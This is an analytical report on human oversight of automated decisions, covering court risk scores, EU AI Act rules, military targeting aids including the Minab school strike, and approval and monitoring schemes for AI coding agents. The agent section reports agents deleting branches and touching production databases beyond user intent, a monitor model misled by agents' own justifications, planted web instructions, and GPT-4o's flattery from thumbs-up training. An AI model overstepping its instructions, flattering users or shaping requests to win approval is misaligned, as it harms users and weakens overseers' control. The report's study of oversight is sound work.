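American courts accepted a version of this principle long before COMPAS. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence hadn't seen in full. The leading opinion found this unfair because the defendant had no chance "to deny or explain" the information. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, a state appeals court later applied the principle to lesser penalties and observed that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct such a report.

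There are two arguments for disclosing information about a risk score to the defendant. The first is that disclosure catches errors, though this argument could fail if defendants never found any. The second is that people are entitled to answer the case against them, even when their answer changes nothing. Both arguments apply whether or not the judge trusts the score. If anything, a defendant most needs to be able to challenge a judge who is confident in it.

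This rules out some trust-adaptive designs. Suppose a court program worked like Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant, giving reasons for the score when a judge doubted it and reasons against it when a judge believed it. Two defendants with identical records would then have different files if one judge doubted the score and the other believed it. The program would have to give both judges and both defendants all the reasons, and could vary only which ones each judge saw first. The defence lawyer's job at a hearing already includes giving the reasons against the score, but the lawyer can do this only with the necessary material.

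Courts can address companies' legitimate concern about trade secrets by ordering lawyers to keep a formula confidential. Defendants would also find it difficult to game a published formula when most of it concerns past arrests. A stronger objection to disclosure is that nobody can inspect how a judge weighs different factors either. But a judge has to state reasons that a higher court can review, and a flawed formula repeats its mistake in every court that uses it.

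### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the remedy is to stop using black box models, whose workings people can't follow because they are too complicated or their owners keep them secret. Explanations added afterwards only approximate the model. If an explanation matched the model every time, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one defendant in ten, and nobody knows which.

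Rudin's alternative for courts is a short rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a study that Justice Abrahamson cites, a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) also did as well as COMPAS.

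The PSA is readable in this sense, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes how it works. These are its points for the risk of missing court:

| Fact about the arrestee | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 |
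| A missed court date longer ago than that | 1 |

Point totals from 0 to 7 convert to a score from 1 to 6. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed court date has 4 points, which gives a score of 4. If the person was in hospital on that date and the court strikes the entry, the total drops to 2 and the score to 3. The defence can work this out by hand, whereas Loomis had no way to do so for his own score.

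One reply is that a readable model won't always be as accurate as a black box. If it were two percentage points worse, it would misjudge 200 more people in every 10,000. Rudin's later proposal would allow a black box if its user proves that no readable model is nearly as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, predicts that black boxes would rarely or never pass this test for high-stakes decisions. That seems right for criminal records, where predictions depend mostly on a few facts, but I'm less sure about medical scans.

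London's argument from medicine, that proof of accuracy matters more than reasons, has less force in court. A patient mostly wants a treatment that works, but a defendant also has a right to respond to the score, and a validation study of 10,000 other people doesn't help them show that it relied on a wrongly recorded arrest.

However, readable models may not help the supervisor. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked thousands of people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should, and worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload. The Dane County result fits this finding, since the PSA's formula is public and the judge's decisions still didn't improve. The case for readable scores therefore rests more on helping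 defendants and their lawyers than on helping judges. That case is still good, because people can see what they are arguing about even when a readable formula is unfair. In *Loomis*, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

European law sets separate rules for the people who use a system and the people it affects. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance lists tools that estimate the risk of reoffending for criminal courts as high-risk under the AI Act. These tools don't qualify for the exemption for minor tasks because they profile individuals. A fixed table of points like the PSA's may not count as AI under the Act.

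The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what a developer must tell the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These requirements would replace the vaguest Wisconsin caution with figures. However, the instructions go to the court, not to the defendant.

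According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so they vary with the stakes, but the article doesn't mention varying them with a supervisor's trust. Awareness may not change decisions, since the participants who read the Wisconsin warnings were also aware of the score's limits and made the same bail decisions.

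According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone who suffers a legal or similarly serious effect from a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Other laws can restrict this right.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

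| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for court risk tools | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same articles, for tools already on the market by then, with no significant design change, and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, which the amendment didn't change |

Article 86 is formally in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the section defining them doesn't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a defendant can use Article 86 before then, and a court may have to decide. An older risk tool could probably stay in use until August 2030 without meeting any of these requirements.

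It is also uncertain how much an explanation under Article 86 must contain. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. The article's wording allows less. In a case like Loomis's, a court could explain that the score had supported the decision to refuse probation, which the judge had already told him. It isn't clear that he would also learn how much his 12 arrests had counted.

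## Military systems: reconnaissance, agent transparency and targeting

Unlike Eric Loomis, who could read the report about him and correct the facts in it, people who live near a military target cannot check a targeting recommendation, so the soldiers and analysts who review it have to catch its mistakes. Most experiments on what to show such reviewers use simulated missions. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a program varied the information according to both the supervisor's estimated trust and how serious an error would be.

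### A robot that scouts buildings

Participants had to search 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. Before they entered each one, a robot looked inside and recommended light or heavy armour, and they chose which to wear. The table shows how long each choice took, including 20 seconds of recovery for anyone who met gunmen in light armour.

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds |
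| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

Half the buildings held gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, which participants didn't know. The robot was useful only to people who could tell when its recommendation of light armour was wrong. Always obeying that recommendation adds an average of 9 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while wearing heavy armour instead adds 7. Someone who always obeyed the robot would therefore average 8 seconds per building, compared with 7 for someone who always wore heavy armour and 5 for someone who always chose correctly.

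The robot's display had three levels of transparency. At the low level, the robot reported whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected. The high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine themselves.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

Akash and colleagues chose the display with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when something important is hidden. The hidden things here are the person's trust and workload, each of which is either low or high. The program can observe only whether the person agrees with the robot and how long they take to respond. For each building it goes through these steps:

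1. It starts with a probability that trust is high and a probability that workload is high. For a new participant these are 87% and 69%.
2. It notes the robot's recommendation and whether the previous one was right, and picks a display.
3. It records the person's choice and response time.
4. It updates both probabilities and carries them over to the next building.

The update has two parts. The program first allows for the chance that the recommendation and display have changed the person's trust. It then weighs each possible state by how well it explains the response:

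new probability of a state ∝ chance of the response in that state × sum over old states of (chance of moving to the new state × old probability)

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the robot recommends light armour to a new participant, who refuses. Suppose also that a trusting person has an 80% chance of remaining trusting after seeing the display, and a distrustful person has a 40% chance of becoming trusting. These two figures are invented, but the starting probabilities and the chances of refusal are Akash and colleagues' estimates.

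| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| After the display (0.871 × 0.8 + 0.129 × 0.4 for high trust) | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| Chance of refusing in this state | 2.1% | 99.7% |
| The two previous rows multiplied | 1.6% | 25.1% |
| New probability | 6% | 94% |

If the person had agreed, the probability of high trust would have risen to 99.9%. Response time indicates workload in the same way. Responses average about 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3 seconds when it is high, and a response faster than 1.19 seconds suggests low workload.

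To pick a display, the program needs a reward, which here is a penalty in seconds:

reward = ζ × (−seconds the armour choice costs) + (1 − ζ) × (−seconds spent responding)

The designer sets the weight ζ (zeta). At 0.5, a second lost to a bad choice counts the same as a second of thinking. At 0.95, it counts 19 times as much. The program calculates the expected reward over the coming buildings for each display and each hidden state, counting later buildings slightly less. It then averages these rewards over the states, weighted by their current probabilities. To keep the calculation short, it assumes that the hidden states will become visible after the next step.

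Suppose a trusting person would lose 57 seconds in the long run with the danger bar and 55 with the images, while a distrustful person would lose 54 with the bar and 59 with the images. If the probability of high trust is 6%, the average loss is about 54 seconds with the bar and 59 with the images, so the program shows the bar. At 99.9%, the averages are about 57 and 55, so it adds the images.

### More detail for trusting people

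Akash and colleagues estimated the model from data on 196 people, who each completed one mission with each display. They then tested three adaptive versions, with weights of 0.5, 0.91 and 0.95, on 197 others. The version with equal weights (0.5) never showed the images because they took too long to read. The other two showed them when trust was very probably high, to stop people from following bad advice. The rule from driving research is the opposite, since it gives trusting users no explanation.

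People made the best choices when they always saw the images, but they were also slowest. The adaptive versions fell between the low and high displays on both measures. With the version that used a weight of 0.91, people chose better but more slowly than when they always saw the danger bar. Adapting the display therefore let the designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed. It is less clear whether estimating trust helped, because no group saw the images at random buildings. A program that showed them at every third building might have produced a similar compromise.

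The estimate also hardly measures trust. In the model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98% of the time and people with low trust refuse almost 100% of the time, so "high trust" means little more than "has just agreed". A participant who sees a gunman in a thermal image and sensibly refuses light armour counts as distrustful. Akash and colleagues also call people's readiness to obey recommendations of heavy armour overtrust. But obeying those recommendations adds 7 seconds and refusing them adds 17 on average, so even someone who knew exactly how unreliable the robot was should have obeyed.

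### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

A software agent that plans missions can show its plan, its reasons for the plan and how uncertain it is about the outcome, rather than raw evidence such as images. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, added these one at a time for people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. Performance and trust rose with each addition, and people took no longer to respond. Military Embedded Systems reports that, in a series of experiments in the same US Army research programme, people with a more transparent agent were also better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

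In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People made better decisions when RoboLeader gave reasons for its suggestions. But when it also showed the age of the report behind each suggestion, without indicating how much less an older report should count, performance fell and automation bias rose.

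A companion paper, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), calls the added information ambiguous and found that it increased both effort and complacent behaviour. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also looked at eye movements and concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were probably overwhelmed. Both groups might accept a wrong route, but they would need different help.

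The two lines of research are compatible. An agent's uncertainty about a plan directly helps the supervisor decide whether to accept it, but the age of a report helps only if the supervisor knows how fast the situation changes. After an hour, a report of gunmen on a road may be far too old, but a report of a collapsed bridge is as useful as when it was made.

### Finding the hostile ship

An explanation can also raise trust without changing what people do. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people each steered a ship on a simplified radar screen with six others. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants had to identify the hostile ship by moving around and watching which ship reacted. From the sixth move, an automated aid highlighted the most likely suspect.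 Half the participants also saw a reason, for instance that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their last 15 moves.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Followed the aid, all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |

Only the difference in trust is significant. The aid was right 87% of the time, so each participant saw only about two wrong highlights in 16 trials, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in overreliance. There was no sign that giving reasons reduced overreliance, and it didn't improve accuracy either. With the aid, people were right 75% of the time, well below the aid's own 87%, partly because they rejected roughly one in ten of its correct highlights.

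People read the reasons at first, since they paused for longer when the first one appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task left them little spare memory to use the information. Another problem may be that the reasons came from the same count that picked the ship. If a participant happened to sail alongside a harmless patrol, the aid could highlight the patrol and correctly report that it had made the same moves as the participant. If the aid had suggested turning to see whether the ship followed, people could have tested the highlight.

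### Knowing a little about AI

Training is another way to correct reliance, but a little knowledge may make people over-rely on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the task's difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

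The study compared members of the public who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show how a training course would affect soldiers. It does give armies a reason to test whether a short introduction to AI makes operators better at rejecting wrong advice, or only more willing to accept advice in general.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

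The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest targets and ways to attack them.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials. Several outlets cite officials who say the United States hit the school by mistake. President Trump blamed Iran in March, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

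The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. US databases listed the compound as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But new walls and entrances had apparently cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

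Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said that some users relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software.

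In earlier reporting, officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite images. The earlier and later accounts could both be partly right, since people could have made the original mistake years before the war, and overreliance on Maven could help explain why nobody caught it.

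The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, some people had the warning that Maven's users expected but didn't get. The users may never have seen it, or the two sets of sources may disagree about what happened. If users never saw a warning, they need to be shown one, but if people saw it and dismissed it, a rule needs to block the strike until someone has checked the site.

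EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. Human involvement matters for responsibility, but it doesn't show that the human had the means to notice the error. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, in part because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

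### What a reviewer would have needed

A full explanation of how Maven ranked its targets would probably not have saved the school. If the compound was recorded as a military site, a sound ranking could still have put it near the top. The reviewer needed to know what evidence that record was based on.

| Information | What it could have revealed at Minab |
|---|---|
| Date when someone last confirmed the site's use | Whether the confirmation was older than the walls of 2017 |
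| Number of independent sources | Whether several entries all repeated one old record |
| Evidence against the classification | The analyst's note, the school's own website and its entry on Google Maps |
| Checks the software had not made | Nobody could count on Maven to find outdated records |

The convoy experiment suggests that a date alone might have confused a reviewer more than it helped, so the date needs some indication of what it implies. Suppose that 1% of sites change their use each year. A record confirmed a year ago then has a 1% chance of being wrong because the site has changed, and a record confirmed ten years ago has nearly a 10% chance. The 1% is invented, but an army could estimate the real rate by rechecking a sample of old sites. A note such as "Last confirmed ten years ago; about one in ten such sites has changed" would give a reviewer a clear reason to ask for a new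 image.

Figures on Maven's general accuracy would have been much less useful, because they measure how well it recognises objects in images, not how often the database is wrong about what a building is for. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the company has since added features to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that they have already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, but it could recreate the original problem if reviewers take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. The screen should therefore list what the software checked and what it couldn't, such as "No conflict found in two databases; no image since 2016", rather than just show a green tick.

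Reviewers need all of this information however much they trust Maven. Someone who doubts Maven also needs to know that a record is ten years old. A program could still check for overtrust, as the one in the drone experiment did, and warn a reviewer who kept approving old records without opening them.

### Speed, secrecy and an enemy

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for extra confirmation. The group at US Central Command that works to limit civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person working without a break for those 24 hours would have had 86 seconds to check each of 1,000 targets, but more of the checking could have happened earlier. Analysts compile lists of fixed targets long before a war, and Albergotti's sources describe another human review one or two days before a strike.

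When time is short, a few specific warnings are more useful than longer explanations. If software flagged the 50 most doubtful of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to check, ten reviewers could finish in two and a half hours. A reviewer who ran out of time could postpone the strike on a doubtful building. Delay may make the strike less useful, since an enemy can empty a building after the first attack, but a building can't be moved like a missile launcher.

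A demand for speed can lead a program to show people less. When Akash and colleagues set the weight ζ so that a second of thinking counted as much as a second lost to a bad choice, their program never showed the images. Their penalties covered only delay and injury to the participant's own side. If a targeting program were built the same way, its reward would not favor slowing a reviewer down to protect a school unless the designers included civilian deaths and gave them enough weight.

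Secrecy keeps information from reviewers as well as from the public. An agency may have good reason to hide an informant's identity even from its own targeting staff, but it can still show them how old the information is, what type of source it came from and whether a second source confirms it. The school's existence wasn't secret, since it had its own website, and the note from 2019 reportedly went astray because two systems weren't connected.

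Secrecy also weakens feedback. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people learned within seconds whether the assistant had been right, and in the military image task by Freel and colleagues, participants could tell when the AI had made a mistake. A targeting officer, by contrast, may never learn who was in a building. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, nobody can give reviewers a meaningful track record. Outside evidence is thin, but Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

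A system's track record is less dependable when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Patients don't try to mislead a hospital's diagnostic program, but an army may camouflage its vehicles or set out decoys. Software that was right 90% of the time last month can do much worse once the enemy learns how it identifies targets. An enemy can also fake evidence that a building is civilian, for example by painting playground markings on a barracks. The reviewer then needs confirmation from a source the enemy is unlikely to control. If doubt remains, the laws of war require the reviewer to treat a school as civilian.

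The enemy may also jam the system altogether. Patton and colleagues removed the aid for the last two trials, and people then found the hostile ship less often than they had before using the aid.

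## AI agents that ask for approval before they act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write files, run commands or send messages as well as answer questions. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. At some steps, a person has to approve the action before the software carries it out. In one afternoon, a programmer supervising an agent might get requests to list the files in a folder, rename a variable and delete a customer database, all in the same small box with the same button. Someone who reviews military targets knows that every item on the list could lead to deaths, but the stakes of an agent's requests vary so much that a designer has to judge them action by action.

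Most of the public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from showing the date to wiping a disk.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97 of them, so neither figure proves carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, though some of those rejections are probably about taste and not safety.

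Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people were paying attention. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

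| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, an overreliance rate of 86%, while the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those two figures come from different people, and the group that reached 50 may include a larger share of people who click quickly.

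The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder, much as people checked mazes more carefully for 50 cents than for one cent. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without stopping. Still, even if the real figure were several times higher than 5%, manual approval would be a poor safeguard.

Constant approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead some users to stop reviewing actions altogether.

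### Overtrust or a change of method

Users approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a February 2026 study by Anthropic. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

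Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just be adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. It also suggests that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

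An agent that can finish a hard task may still cause damage along the way. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared server) after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a production database, the live one that customers depend on. In each case the model was trying to help but did more than the user intended, and more skill doesn't obviously prevent this.

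The usage data can't show whether experienced users overtrust the agent, since it doesn't record which of the actions they let through were harmful. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average without anyone changing their mind. But if step-by-step approval caught only one in 20 dangerous commands, giving it up loses little and looks reasonable for most coding.

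Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the harm develops slowly enough to stop. A programmer can halt an agent that is rewriting the wrong module, but a deletion is over in less than a second. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions in parallel, too many to watch closely, and checks in when necessary. Kai switches back to approving each item when the work touches other teams, for instance when Claude comments on a colleague's code. The amount of supervision then depends on who would be affected by a mistake, though Kai presumably trusts the agent equally in both kinds of work.

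### Asking only about risky actions

Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment, makes a similar distinction in software. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team plans in August. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
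2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the files, lets the user review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second language model, which allows or blocks it.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision back to the person. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for the company's always-on agents, with rules that the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts.

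In Anthropic's tests of the first version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But the check still lets a person focus on far fewer requests. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, someone who had to approve them all would see one dangerous request in every 1,000. If they reviewed only what the check blocked, they would see about 48 requests, of which eight would be dangerous, or one in six, which is often enough to make reading them worthwhile.

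Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In auto mode, a user's trust can also reduce the number of questions about small actions, but it can't remove the check on the commands that could do the most damage. Many users had written rules that allow any program in a common language to run, which amounts to allowing everything. Auto mode suspends those rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

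Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people in an experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice is sound only if people are more attentive when they see few requests and know that each one matters. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it.

### What an approval request should contain

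A person can judge an approval request only if it states what the action will do, whether it can be undone, what the agent has checked, and what the agent couldn't find out. Suppose a user types "Tidy up the project and free some disk space", and the agent proposes two actions.

| | Formatting change | File deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Changes the spacing in 38 source files | Deletes 212 exported reports from a drive that the whole team uses |
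| Reversibility | One command restores the old files | Permanent: no version control, and no backup since March |
| Evidence | All tests pass after the change | No code in the project refers to the files |
| Uncertainty | Nothing important | Someone opened one of them nine days ago, and the agent can't tell who |
| User's instruction | "Tidy up the project" | "Free some disk space", which doesn't mention these files |
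| Ask first? | No, list it in the summary afterwards | Yes |

The same calculation as for the film and the drug dose supports the last row. If there is a 2% chance that the user dislikes the formatting and undoing it costs $1, asking first could save at most two cents, while reading the request for 20 seconds costs 33 cents at $60 an hour. If there is a 5% chance that someone needs the reports and replacing them would cost $4,000, the expected loss is $200. A user who catches half of these mistakes saves an average of $100 by reading for a minute. A user who has clicked through 50 routine requests and catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $10. The request about formatting therefore wastes more than 33 cents, because it also makes the request about the reports less useful.

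Often an agent can do better than ask for approval by making its action reversible, which protects even a user who approves everything. For example, instead of deleting reports to free space, it could move them to a holding folder for 30 days. The space would be freed a month later, and someone could fix a mistake in a few minutes.

Software should fill in as much of the request as it can from the files themselves, without relying on the agent's account. Anthropic gave the second model the user's messages and the agent's commands but withheld the agent's reasons, because a line such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" could lead the model to a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the second model worse at catching agents that overstepped. The hiring charts that made wrong scores more convincing suggest that a human approver could be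 just as easy to persuade. The agent's reasons are also worthless if the agent has read a web page containing instructions planted by an attacker.

The row for the user's instruction is based on the second model's mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. If the approval request shows which words the agent is relying on, the user can say in seconds whether that is what they meant.

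*What Your AI Approval Button Hides* (Bartak, 2026) proposes that a request to approve a message show the exact text, the recipient, the consequence, the evidence and any missing facts. It also proposes cancelling the approval if the recipient changes, which is a good idea because approval to email one colleague shouldn't cover sending the same email to the whole company. Bartak works for a software vendor and hasn't tested the design.

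### Wording uncertainty so that people use it

The row for uncertainty is the hardest to write, because a vague "this may be wrong" gives a person little to check. In a 2024 experiment that offers some guidance, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less, and their own answers were more often right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

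*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the system's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that an agent asking for approval to delete reports should link to the log of who has opened them, rather than write a paragraph on why deleting them is fine.

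Longer explanations can also mislead. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The uncertainty an agent expresses therefore has to vary with the case, or supervisors will click past it. All three experiments concerned answers to questions, and people may respond differently when approving an action such as a deletion.

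### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One reason it gives in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that its models now take more consequential actions. One of the spec's five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", in the words of Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

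Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old. The model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but it should leave the decision to them. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

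OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of the document to the user level, so users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little difference in practice. It does give trusting users more freedom to turn off the information they are most likely to need. Auto mode is stricter on this point because it ignores a user's broadest permissions.

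Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. On long tasks, Claude should avoid needless stops, for instance by making its choices reversible or by continuing to work while it waits for an answer. But it should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. The table for the two file changes is based on similar reasoning.

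These documents describe aims, and models don't always meet them. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery at the time. OpenAI traced this partly to training that rewarded the model when users clicked a thumbs-up. Approval buttons carry the same risk if developers train an agent on which requests people accept. The agent could learn to write requests that are easy to accept, and a rising approval rate would then be weak evidence that its actions were safe.
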